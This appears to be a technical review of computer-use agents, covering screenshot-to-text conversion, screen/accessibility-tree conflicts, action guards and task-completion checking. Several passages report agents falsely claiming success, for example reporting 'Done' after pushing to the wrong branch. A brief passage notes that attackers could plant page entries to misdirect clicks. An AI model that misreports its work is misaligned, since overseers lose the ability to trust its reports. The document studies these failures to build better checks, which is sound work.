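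The mismatch hurt the smaller text model more. At 3 billion parameters, the text route's score fell by 26.6 points to 50.14 percent, and its lead over the vision-language model was no longer statistically clear. Writing the distances in metres didn't help this model, which then scored 44.22 percent, apparently because it handled the arithmetic poorly. The larger text model scored slightly higher with metres than with phrases, at 59.63 against 58.60 percent.

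Which method is faster depends on how many questions the agent asks about each image. Detection and distance estimation took about 0.95 seconds per image, and the 7-billion-parameter text model then took 0.24 seconds per answer. The vision-language model was slightly faster for a single question, at 1.11 seconds. For ten questions about one image, the text method took 3.27 seconds, and the vision-language model took 3.70 seconds when it reused its processed image. A desktop agent usually makes one decision per screenshot, so it would gain little from this saving.

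### One scene from image to answer

Xu and Sankar published some of the texts exactly as the model received them. In one scene, the system reported 20 objects: six bollards, four bikes, two benches, two chairs, two poles, two trees, a cone and a door. It marked 12 of them as uncertain.

The nearest object was a bollard 7.81 metres away at 36.2 degrees to the left. The serializer described its position as "5 to 15 meters away, on the left side". A door at 16.97 metres and 11.2 degrees to the right became "over 15 meters away, in the center". The text also listed the bollard as the nearest object and the door as the next nearest.

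The question was how many trash cans were visible. The correct answer was one, but the detectors had missed it, so trash cans appeared in neither the counts nor the list of objects. The text model had no way to recover the missing can, and better reasoning would only have made the model more likely to conclude that there were none. The text also did not include whether the system had looked for trash cans. A vision-language model or a second detector could still have found the can in the image.

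A text model can also answer correctly by luck when the text omits an object. In another scene, the text omitted a railing, and the question was how far away the nearest railing was. Five of the seven kinds of object in the text were "over 15 meters away", which was also the correct answer for the railing. A model that guessed the most common distance would have been right without any evidence about the railing, and a log of correct answers would not show the missed detection.

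Uncertainty can also get lost, as in the trash can scene. The nearest bollard was an uncertain detection, but the line about it did not mark it as uncertain. The full list did, but the serializer includes that list only for counting questions. For a question about distance, the text would show that two of the six bollards were uncertain, but not that the nearest was one of them. If that detection was false, the nearest real bollard was 17.91 metres away and the right answer was "over 15 meters".

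### What to put in the text

Xu and Sankar designed their serializer after examining errors in an earlier version. In 54 of the 98 errors on questions about the nearest object's distance, the detected objects gave the right answer. The text model could receive a distance of 4.2 metres and still choose the wrong range. A program doesn't make this mistake, so it should do any counting, comparison or conversion that has an exact answer. On an expenses page, a program should add up the extracted amounts, and the model should decide which of them the user wants to claim.

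Code can also turn a detection error into a confident wrong answer. A program that picked a single answer from the detected objects was right on only 61 percent of the campus questions, but the right answer was among its top two choices 82 percent of the time. Xu and Sankar therefore included the program's second choice in the text as well.

Reporting doubtful detections is better than deleting them. Removing the suspect ones lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.2 points, while removing exactly the false ones would have raised it by 5.9, so the confidence marks were too inaccurate to use as a filter. For the settings page, the serializer could write `checkbox "Email me receipts": probably ticked, uncertain` and add `dialogs: searched for, none found`. The developer would need to check on real screenshots how often "uncertain" items are wrong.

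The harness should also keep the original image for questions that cannot be answered from the text. Perfect detections would have raised the 7-billion-parameter text model's score by 18 points, while increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised it by only 2.2 points. Missing and mistaken detections were therefore the main limit on the model's score.

The image also helps the agent check its own work. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) found that written descriptions of what had changed on a screen were not enough to judge reliably whether an action had worked. A converter also gives attackers another model to fool, and an agent can follow a wrong list despite having a correct picture, as happened with the robot that received other objects' positions.

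Sending both the image and the text every time does not always help. In Kim and colleagues' test, adding captions to the images slightly lowered accuracy. A harness could instead send only the text by default and let the model request a crop when the text omits an item the model needs, marks it as uncertain, or shows that a search found nothing. The harness should also occasionally send the full image without a request, because the model won't request a crop to find a control it has no reason to expect.

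## Handling disagreement between the screen and its text description

An agent may receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree that disagree. Suppose the agent has just ticked the "Email me receipts" box. The screenshot shows the tick, but the harness read the tree before it updated, so the tree still lists the box as unchecked. If the agent relies on the tree, it clicks again and switches the receipts off.

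### How the screen and the text come apart

A harness captures the DOM and then the screenshot, so the DOM is stale if the page changes in between. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected such cases from 38 live websites by saving the DOM, waiting, and then taking the screenshot. They found 65 elements, such as clocks, counters and tickers, whose text had changed. They chose how long to wait, so this count doesn't show how often an ordinary harness would run into the problem.

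A tree can also list ghost elements, which have no counterpart on the screen. On the settings page, a ghost might be a "Delete account" button in a panel that has already closed. For *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022), 15 workers compared 59,555 Android screens with their trees and flagged at least one invalid element on 37.4 percent of the screens. Not all of these were ghosts, because the workers also flagged boxes that covered only part of a control and greyed-out controls in the background. Two people re-examined 250 flagged elements for Zhang and colleagues and agreed that 114 were absent from the screen.

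Some elements appear only on the screen. On Linux desktops that use GNOME, notification banners appear in screenshots but not in the list of open windows, according to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026). A harness that looks for new pop-ups by checking that list would miss these banners.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Web developers can give an element an `aria-label` (a name for screen readers) or a `title` (usually shown as a tooltip). Neither has to match the visible text, and Zhang and colleagues found 160 clear mismatches on the 38 sites.

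Many controls on phone screens have no label. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone tasks that developers use to train agents. Only 57 percent of the elements counted as needing a description had one, and for input controls such as text fields and checkboxes the figure was 27 percent. The overall figure is probably slightly too low, because the count includes some decorative images that need no description.

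### Changing the text while the screen stays the same

Zhang and colleagues used 735 test items to see whether models follow the screen or the text when the two disagree. Each item has a screenshot, a text description of the interface, and a multiple-choice question about one element. In one item, a control on a web page reads "Reservations", but the team changed its text in the DOM to "Budget Truck".

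The model answers the same question several times, for example with the screenshot and an accurate text description, with the screenshot and a wrong one, and with the screenshot alone. Only one input changes at a time, so any change in the answer must come from that input. A program scores each answer, and the answer that matches the screen always counts as correct.

| Items | Number | How the text differs from the screen |
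|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | The team swapped in other text from the page |
| Phone icons, images and switches | 50 | The team described them as text labels |
| Desktop toolbar items | 60 | The team described icons as text labels, or the reverse |
| Elements on live websites | 225 | Mismatches that the team found and did not edit |
| Phone elements flagged as ghosts | 250 | Possible mismatches that the team did not edit |
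| Visible phone controls | 30 | None, as a check on basic perception |

The main measure is the perception-fusion gap, the share of correctly read screen values that a model abandons when the text contradicts them:

gap = items read correctly from the screenshot alone but answered with the wrong text when both are present ÷ items read correctly from the screenshot alone

Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 items correctly from the screenshot alone. When it also receives the wrong text, it gives the wrong text as its answer on 53 items, and 45 of those are among the 90 it had read correctly. The gap is 45 ÷ 90, or 50 percent. The other 8 items don't count, because the model had not read the screen correctly in the first place. (These numbers are invented.)

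The table gives the results for text on web pages, in percent. The team computed the gap in the last column using only items that the model had read correctly from a tight crop of the element, which rules out lucky guesses based on the rest of the page.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed the wrong text | Gap | Gap, crop check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | 51 | – |
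| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 69 | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | 57 | – |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 30 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 71 | 77 |

All seven models read the screen with 85 to 93 percent accuracy but then discarded 30 to 75 percent of what they had read. Larger size did not prevent this, since the gap for Qwen3-VL-30B was more than twice that of the smaller, older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

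Models followed wrong text less often when asked about a control's type. On the phone icons, images and switches, five of the seven models gave the answer shown on the screen at least 80 percent of the time. The other two each followed the text on about 60 percent of those items. They were GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the OpenAI models, and OS-Atlas-7B, which was trained to act on lists of interface elements.

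#### What the instructions leave open

The prompt did not tell the models which source to prefer. When the team told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authority, its gap on web text fell from 51 to 5 percent. Putting the image before the text reduced the share of wrong text it followed from 55 to 24 percent. GPT-5.4 could therefore use the screen when told to, and much of its gap seems to come from a default preference for text. A developer can easily change both the instruction and the order of the inputs.

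The comparison with people has the same complication. Two people who saw the screenshot and the wrong text followed the text on 3 percent of 120 items, but their task was to pick the value on the screen, and they could answer that they couldn't tell. On the web items alone, they followed the text 5 percent of the time. When told that the screenshot was the authority, GPT-5.4 followed the text on 10 percent of its web items, much closer to the human rate than its original 55 percent.

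### Stale values and ghosts on real screens

Wrong text inserted by a researcher could be more misleading than anything an agent would meet in practice. The unedited items help address this concern. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model's answer followed the text, which for ghosts means reporting the element as visible.

| Model | Different `aria-label` | Different `title` | Stale value | Ghost element |
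|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 3 | 38 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2 | 1 | 76 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 2 | 88 | 94 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2 | 8 | 45 | 75 |

Mismatched labels and tooltips rarely misled the models, perhaps because they usually describe an element instead of repeating its text. Stale values misled the models far more often. An old stock price looks as plausible as the current one, and it appears where the answer should be.

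The stale results come from only 42 items on 11 websites, after the team removed items whose screen value its annotators could not confirm. The lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval is 25 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75 percent for InternVL3-8B. These models clearly have the problem, but the exact rates are uncertain.

All four models in this test have downloadable weights. The study's three closed models, all from OpenAI, answered only an earlier set of 310 items, which did not include the live websites. The study therefore provides no evidence about how GPT-5.4 handles stale pages, and it included no Claude or Gemini models.

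The team also always captured the DOM before the screenshot, so the screenshot was newer. If a harness takes the screenshot first, the DOM may have the current value, and a model that always prefers the screen would then be wrong. A harness can include the time of each capture in the model's input, and it can capture both again when they disagree about a value that matters.

The ghost results combine errors a model would have made from the screenshot alone with errors caused by adding the tree. Given only the screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B noticed only 45 percent of the missing elements. When the tree was added, it changed its answer to "visible" for 98 percent of those. Qwen3-VL-30B did so for only 2 percent of the ghosts it had noticed, but it followed three-quarters of the stale values, so a developer can't use a test on one kind of mismatch to predict how a model will handle another.

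### The effect of one copied value

To find out which part of the text caused the errors, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on web items where it had followed the wrong text. They set the vectors of the tokens that spelled the wrong value to zero. In the Reservations example, this would erase "Budget Truck" and leave the rest of the DOM text in place. The model switched to the answer on the screen in 63 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when they erased the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

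Two other models showed the same pattern more weakly. Erasing the value changed 56 percent of OS-Atlas-7B's answers and 30 percent of InternVL3-8B's, while erasing random tokens changed 5 and 8 percent. The team could not edit GPT-5.4's vectors, but deleting the value from its input text reduced the share of web items on which it followed the text from 55 to 14 percent.

One copied string therefore explains most of the errors on web text for some models, though not for InternVL3-8B. It does not explain the errors on desktop toolbars, where erasing the value changed only 5 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers.

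The team also argues that the models process the visual evidence and then override it, because the image gradients, which measure how much small changes in the image would affect the answer, were above zero on every item. This is weak evidence, since almost any input a network processes has some effect on its output. The models' accuracy from the screenshot alone is better evidence that they could extract the right answer from the image.

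#### When the text rescues the screen

An agent told to ignore the text would lose useful information when the screenshot is unreadable. In a control with 180 items, the team blurred the element until it was unreadable and kept the text correct. From the blurred screenshot alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B scored 54 and 59 percent, close to guessing between two options. With the correct text, they scored 95 and 100 percent.

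When the text description was wrong and the element was blurred, one model repeated the wrong value 84 percent of the time and the other 92 percent. They had no way to detect the error, so this was hardly a failure of judgement. When an agent works from a shrunken 4K screenshot, labels may be illegible, and the accessibility tree will often be the better source. A useful rule for choosing between the two would depend on whether the model can read the element, which the harness can test by sending the model an enlarged crop.

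### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

Because a wrong answer causes harm only if the agent acts on it, Zhang and colleagues asked models to click an element with a given label in two test environments, the Android emulator AndroidWorld and the set of small web tasks MiniWoB++. The models chose an element by its number in a list. The team swapped the target's text with another element's in that list, but left the screenshot and all positions unchanged.

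Three open models clicked the element with the misleading text in 80 to 100 percent of cases. When the text was correct, they clicked the wrong element in at most 5 percent of cases. On the emulator, the team could check 36 wrong taps, and 25 of them opened the wrong page.

This test is demanding because, to click the right element, a model has to detect that the list is wrong, find the label on the screen, and work out from the positions which number belongs to it. GPT-5.4 did a similar task with 120 web items. It clicked the wrong element 65 percent of the time when its earlier answer had followed the wrong text, compared with 26 percent when its answer had followed the screen. In all other cases it reported that it could not find the element, which is much safer than clicking the wrong one, but means it apparently never clicked the right one.

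#### Names and coordinates

How an agent specifies its clicks has a large effect. The team tested four formats with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same Android screens, with these results in percent.

| Agent responds with | Wrong click, correct text | Followed swapped text | Wrong click, swapped text | Acted on an unrendered element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 43 | 11 | 50 | 84 |
| Element ID | 12 | 64 | 84 | 94 |
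| Number in the list | 4 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Text label | 2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The more directly the response names an entry in the list, the more often wrong text misleads the agent. Wrong text has little effect on coordinate responses, but with coordinates this model missed 43 percent of targets even when the text was correct. If the text were wrong on a share p of screens, the error rates would be 43 + 7p percent for coordinates and 4 + 91p percent for list numbers. Coordinates would have the lower error rate only if the text were wrong on more than about 46 percent of screens.

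That calculation applies to a small general model. UGround and Aguvis, two models trained to click coordinates, followed the swapped text on only 2 to 7 percent of items. On the web tasks, UGround clicked the wrong place 5 percent of the time and Aguvis 11 percent, but on Android the rates were 36 and 20 percent.

Including coordinates in the list gave little protection against elements that were not on the screen. For the last column, the team added an entry for an element that was not on the screen and asked the agent to act on its label. Even with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked 84 percent of the time, presumably at the position given in the list. An attacker who can add entries to a page's text could exploit this.

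When a page changes while an agent is planning its next step, the advantage shifts to selecting elements by name. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on such pages. Pop-ups and shifting layouts did not affect three agents that select elements by name, because the name still led to the same element. Agents that clicked coordinates hit whatever had moved into that spot. One of them, Midscene, also received structured text, but this did not help because it still clicked by position.

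#### Recovering from a wrong first step

An agent that clicks the wrong element can in principle notice and go back. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 62 MiniWoB++ episodes per model, each allowing up to six clicks. They swapped the text only at the first step, and everything the agent saw after that was correct. Success fell from 77–86 percent to 21–29 percent across the three models.

Recovery depended on the length of the task. Agents that had followed the wrong text still finished 41 to 63 percent of tasks that normally took one click, but at most 3 percent of those that normally took two or more.

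The 3 percent figure may reflect the tasks as much as the agents. Almost half the episodes required pressing buttons in a set order, and a wrong first press may be impossible to undo. The result is therefore a better guide to actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or submitting a form, than to changing settings, where an agent can untick a box it ticked by mistake.

### Comparing four ways to handle a conflict

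Zhang and colleagues compared four setups on the same clicking tasks:

- With no defence, the agent simply acts.
- With a pixel-priority prompt, the instructions tell the agent to trust the screenshot over the text.
- A refusal check crops the chosen element from the screenshot, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and blocks the click if it doesn't.
- A consistency gate makes the same check but, if it fails, goes through the other elements on the screen until it finds one whose crop shows the target.

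The table shows the range, in percent, across four open models on MiniWoB++. A blocked click counts as an error because the task is still not done.

| Setup | Error, swapped text | Followed swapped text | Error, ghost element | Acted on ghost element | Extra queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96–100 | 93–98 | 76–99 | 69–95 | 0 |
| Pixel-priority prompt | 95–100 | 92–97 | 73–99 | 63–95 | 0 |
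| Refusal check | 96–100 | 22–38 | 79–99 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 56–75 | 28–43 | 46–66 | 3–7 | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt made almost no difference to the open models' clicks, although a similar instruction had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap on questions. The paper attributes this to the action format, because an agent that has to answer with a list number must still use the corrupted list. That is plausible, but the team tested the instruction with GPT-5.4 on questions and with open models on clicks, so GPT-5.4, the stronger model, might have benefited on clicks too.

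The refusal check prevented most wrong clicks but did not increase the number of tasks completed. This would still be a large improvement when paying an invoice, because a person can step in after a refusal but may not be able to reverse a payment. The check also blocks correct actions. With accurate text, it raised the error rate to between 6 and 10 percent on MiniWoB++ and to as much as 48 percent on Android.

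Only the consistency gate reduced both wrong clicks and overall errors, though the agents still failed more than half of the tasks with swapped text. It worked less well on AndroidWorld's crowded screens, where error rates fell from 94–98 percent to 68–94 percent and the gate added 3.3 to 5.5 queries per action. These counts appear to come from screens with a conflict. When the first check passes, the gate should need only one query.

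The gate uses the element positions in the list to make its crops. If a position is wrong, the gate may approve one element and click another. The gate also needs a target that someone can recognise in a crop, such as a button labelled "Save". Checkboxes look alike, so the crop for a checkbox would have to include its label.

### Rechecking just before the action

Even if the screenshot and its text description agree when the agent observes them, either can be out of date by the time it acts. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. In that time, a dialog can open or the agent's own earlier action can move a window.

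The Hybrid Computer Use interface, which raised task scores by combining code, the accessibility tree and the screen, includes two action guards for this problem. Wang and colleagues designed the first for actions that refer to an element in the tree. Just before each action, the guard looks up the element in the running application and checks that it is still the same one and can take the action. If the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the guard rejects the action rather than substituting another element with a similar name. When the agent sends several actions at once, the guard checks each in turn and stops at the first failure.

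The second guard covers clicks at coordinates. It compares the current arrangement of windows with that in the last screenshot, including their stacking order, which window is active, and which window lies under the click. If anything has changed, the guard blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. In one recorded case in LibreOffice Writer, it stopped a batch of actions before any reached the application. GPT-5.4 then chose new coordinates from the new screenshot, and seven actions went through.

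Both guards have gaps. The second compares windows but not their contents, so it would allow a click on a web page where a late-loading advertisement has pushed the Save button down. The first would still find the button. Neither guard compares an element's label with its appearance, so both would accept a Delete button that the tree calls "Save". The consistency gate could catch that error and so complement the guards, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

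It is also unknown how much the guards help, because Wang and colleagues kept them in every version of the interface they tested. Over 1,083 runs with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to the accessibility and visual tools produced errors from stale targets or layouts. That suggests the problem is uncommon on OSWorld's desktops, but the count can't include bad actions that the guards missed.

#### Watching the contents of a page

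Jiang and colleagues built a check for changes inside a web page. While the agent plans, a script in the browser records changes to the DOM and to the size of visible elements. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The team tested this with one agent on 14 cases, ten times each. Without the check, the agent acted on an outdated page in every case, and with the check it never did. Adding a warning about page updates to the prompt made no measurable difference.

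The check leaves about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. However, cancelling an action doesn't complete the task, and a harmless change such as a new advertisement can also trigger the check, so an agent on a busy news site might rarely get to act.

Updating the action can work better than cancelling it if the agent's intention is still right. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had an agent try to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, the agent never hit the balloon when it used the position from its original screenshot. When the harness replaced that position with the latest one just before the click, the agent hit the balloon every time, with no change in response time. But if a trading signal changes from "buy" to "sell" before the agent acts, the agent has to decide again.

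Su and colleagues use a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters to monitor the screen continuously. It can cancel an action whose target has disappeared, or interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog opens. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, a gain of only about two tasks. The time savings were clearer. On OSWorld-Verified, it cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning by a third without lowering the success rate.

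#### Values that change after the agent has read them

The information behind an agent's decision can change while the button it is about to click stays in place. All ten agents in *Atomicity for Agents* failed in such cases, for example when a ticket price rose above the user's limit after the agent had read it.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer closed models on this problem. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the location changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 runs when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. A reminder to check, with a link to the original record, raised this only to 2 of 16. When the page showed the current location, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

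The same model did not need that help in an insurance task where the payment limit changed. It checked the limit again without being told to and succeeded in all 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. This gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

These are small samples from artificial workplaces, but they suggest that the harness should fetch important values again instead of reminding the model to do so. Before an agent submits an expense claim, for instance, the harness could reread the amount, currency and recipient and add them to the model's input. If any of them differs from what the agent read earlier, the harness can stop the submission and let the agent decide again.

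## Checking whether the task was completed

An agent can work from current values and still leave the task unfinished. For example, it may see that the "Email me receipts" box is ticked and report success before pressing Save. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual controls, therefore counts a change only once the agent has committed it, which for some controls means pressing Apply, Save or OK.

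A saved file can mislead in the opposite way. A presentation may contain the right chart and numbers, but the legend may cover two of the bars when the slide is displayed. A program that reads only the chart's data would miss this.

### How far to trust a report of success

*CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 tasks. The agent using qwen3.7-plus reported success 331 times, and 80.7 percent of those reports were correct. The agent using the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B reported success 214 times, and 44.9 percent of those reports were correct. The weaker agent also reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, so a lack of reported failures is not in itself a good sign.

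A website's confirmation can be wrong too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which a forged server reply made a product return appear to go through. Gemini-3.1-Pro accepted the reply and finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

Having a second model read the agent's transcript doesn't reliably show whether the task was completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judge models on customer-service conversations, some of which ended with a false claim of success. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judges gave much higher completion scores to transcripts that used phrases like "successfully updated", whether or not the update had happened.

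False claims made up 45 percent of failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so Advani does not claim that the independent check caused the lower share.

### A checking procedure

A developer can run the check as a separate step after the agent stops:

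1. Name the required outcome before looking at the agent's attempt, including anything that must stay the same.
2. Find the file, database or screen that holds the outcome.
3. Inspect it without relying on the agent's account.
4. Mark each requirement as met, not met or unknown, and give the evidence.

The order of the first two steps is open to debate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write the requirements from the task alone. They found that when a model wrote and scored its requirements in one pass, it fitted them to what the agent had done. But a task such as "save a note" doesn't specify where the application keeps its notes, so a checker that knows nothing about the application may look in the wrong folder. As a compromise, the checking model in *SCOUT* (2026) sees the task and a screenshot from before the agent started,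 then lists what the task asks for, where each item would appear, and which test would show whether it was done.

When checking a task, it is easy to forget the things that must stay the same. In a test of slide editing, *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) fails a slide if the agent changes anything outside the request, even if it makes the requested edit correctly.

### StateAct's final check

StateAct, Yang and colleagues' code-first harness, follows much of this procedure. When the main agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the task and access to the machine, not the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing. The checker can run commands, read files and query web pages, but can't use the editing tools. It must find the result itself and may not accept evidence from a side file that the main agent created. If the checker finds a gap, it sends the main agent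 back to fix it, up to three times.

In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the checker read the calendar's own data, which contained only 8.

The checker's final verdicts were much less impressive. Of the agent's 79 imperfect results on OSWorld 2.0, 76 reached the checker, which rejected 8 and passed 68. It also passed 28 of the 29 fully successful results. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that the whole task was right, since only 29 percent of the results it passed were fully correct, compared with 28 percent of all the results it examined.

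These figures understate the checker's usefulness because they leave out errors that it caught and the agent then fixed. The checker sent the agent back on 28 tasks, 6 of which ended in full success. That fits the earlier finding that StateAct completed about four more tasks with the check than without it. The standard is also strict, since a single failed test makes a result imperfect.

### Structural errors and wrong values

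Yang and colleagues explain the 68 missed results by distinguishing structural errors from wrong values. In a structural error, the result is missing, incomplete, unsaved, or in the wrong place or format, such as a calendar with only 8 of 14 events. A wrong value is incorrect content in a result that is where it should be, such as a calendar that has all 14 events but lists one on the 12th instead of the 21st.

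A checker can often find a structural error from the task alone, because the task specifies the file or the number of items to expect. Coding agents make such errors too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one awaiting review.

A checker can detect a wrong value only by comparing it with the right one. Suppose a user's inbox contains a train receipt for $84 and a later correction to $48. If the agent reports $84, a checker that opens the first receipt will confirm the mistake. Hiding the agent's explanation from the checker doesn't help if both misread the task or rely on the same document.

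The division is less clear than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say their checker can't judge values, but in one of their examples it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original records and rejected one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. It caught this error because a newer email contradicted that record. They also count 14 errors that the checker passed but a structural check could have caught.

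#### Checks with a known answer

Programs written for a particular task can catch wrong values because they contain the expected answer. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such programs for 33 desktop applications. On 120 completed runs, the programs agreed with people's verdicts 113 times, while a model that judged from the screenshots and the agent's log agreed 95 times. The model missed errors that are tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

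Part of that lead came from repairing the programs. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people 85 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the judging model. Wei and colleagues also excluded 17 tasks whose success depended partly on appearance, so the comparison favours programs that read stored data. Their test software tries to save the agent's work before checking it, which could hide the agent's failure to save. In real use, the check should run before anything else saves the file.

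Nobody has the correct result for a new request to check against, but a developer can write rules for tasks that recur. On an expenses page, a program can check that the total equals the sum of the claimed receipts, that no receipt appears twice, and that each amount matches a payment on the bank statement. The last check would also catch the $84 train fare.

### What VeriCUA gained from reading stored data

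*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a checker gains from access to stored data. The checker first explores the application, then lists the requirements and chooses how to test each one. It can view the screen, read files and query databases, but not change them. It marks a requirement as met if persistent data, such as a file, confirms it once, and as not met if two separate checks contradict it. The agent's own report isn't enough to confirm a requirement. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the task was completed, the checker abstains.

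The researchers ran it on AndroidWorld with screen inspection alone and then with code as well. The model behind it was Gemini 3 Flash.

| Measure | Screen only | Screen and code |
|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 45% | 82% |
| Correct among decided runs | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Successful runs recognised (recall) | 57.6% | 87.9% |
| Failed runs wrongly accepted | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Code access let VeriCUA recognise 29 of 33 successful runs, up from 19, without accepting more failed runs. In one case, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. A model judging the final screenshot and an automatically written checking program both accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

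AndroidWorld suits this method unusually well because VeriCUA had full access to the emulated phone, including every data store that the benchmark's own scoring program can read. An outside developer rarely has such access to a commercial app. Each condition had only three wrongly accepted runs, so the test couldn't detect a small change in the rate of wrong acceptances.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that may only appear to contradict this. Its checker agreed with OSWorld-Verified's scoring programs on 83.1 percent of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement fell to 82.0 percent without the checker's command-line and Python tools, and to 79.4 percent without its mouse and keyboard. But a checker that can use the desktop can open a terminal there, so removing the command-line and Python tools may not have cut off its access to stored data. The results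 do show that it helps to operate the application during a check, for example by opening a settings menu that the agent closed. However, a stray click can change the outcome being checked, a risk that read-only tools avoid.

#### Checking a recording

A checker often has only a recording of the run. Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA with three kinds of input on recorded WebArena tasks, which take place on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites.

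| Input | Accuracy | Runs decided from evidence | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Accessibility trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

Accessibility trees alone were cheapest and gave a verdict on the most runs, but they were less accurate. The loss in accuracy may be small, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 runs, where a 3.3-point difference would be two runs.

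Although the first two rows have equal accuracy, they also differ in how often VeriCUA fell back on a quick judgement that a model made before the inspection began. VeriCUA uses this fallback when the evidence doesn't show whether a recorded run completed its task. With screenshots alone, two-thirds of the verdicts came from the fallback. Adding the trees gave far more of the verdicts evidence that a person could review.

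Careful use of screenshots can still catch most failed runs. Rosset and colleagues score every screenshot in a run for its relevance to each requirement, then examine the most relevant ones instead of just the last few. Their checker wrongly accepted 1 percent of failed runs on one set of web tasks and 8 percent on another, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It also rejected about a third of the successful runs.

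When most runs fail, a checker that wrongly accepts only a small share of them can still accept many failed runs relative to successful ones. Most runs in the second set had failed, and the published scores imply that only about six in ten of the runs the checker accepted had succeeded. A developer should therefore measure how many of the accepted runs succeeded on the agent's own tasks.

### Example: a setting

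Suppose the user asks the agent to switch on emailed receipts. Afterwards, `email_receipts` must be `true` for this user's account, and the other settings must be unchanged.

If the harness can query the shop's database, reading the relevant fields after the agent stops shows whether it completed the task. A screenshot of the ticked box is not conclusive. A "Settings saved" message is better evidence than the screenshot, but it could be wrong, like the forged reply to the product return.

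If the agent can't access the database, the next best check is to reload the settings page, so that the browser fetches the values again, and then read the box's state from the accessibility tree or an enlarged screenshot. If the page won't reload, the agent should report that it ticked the box and pressed Save but couldn't confirm the change. None of these checks would show whether the shop's email system works. The user would learn that only from the next purchase.

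### Example: a chart

A user might ask the agent to add a sales chart to a slide without letting the legend overlap the bars. Part of the outcome is stored data (the sales figures), and part is visual (the layout).

Code should check the numbers, because chart bars for 1,240 and 1,204 look nearly identical. It can also read many formatting details from the saved file. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) recommends this for fonts, colours, number formats and cell values.

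Checking a slide's layout requires an image of the finished slide. A program can compare the positions of boxes in the file, but the space that text takes up depends on the font and on where the lines break. *PPTBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild slides as editable files, found 1,864 cases of unexpected line breaks and 658 of text outside its box among 5,714 slides that had passed its initial checks.

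Checking the whole slide once may not be enough either. In another *PPTBench* slide, the agent had replaced a feedback loop with a short upward arrow. The slide looked convincing at full size, but the diagram now showed a different process. The checker should enlarge the chart and examine the legend, labels and bars separately.

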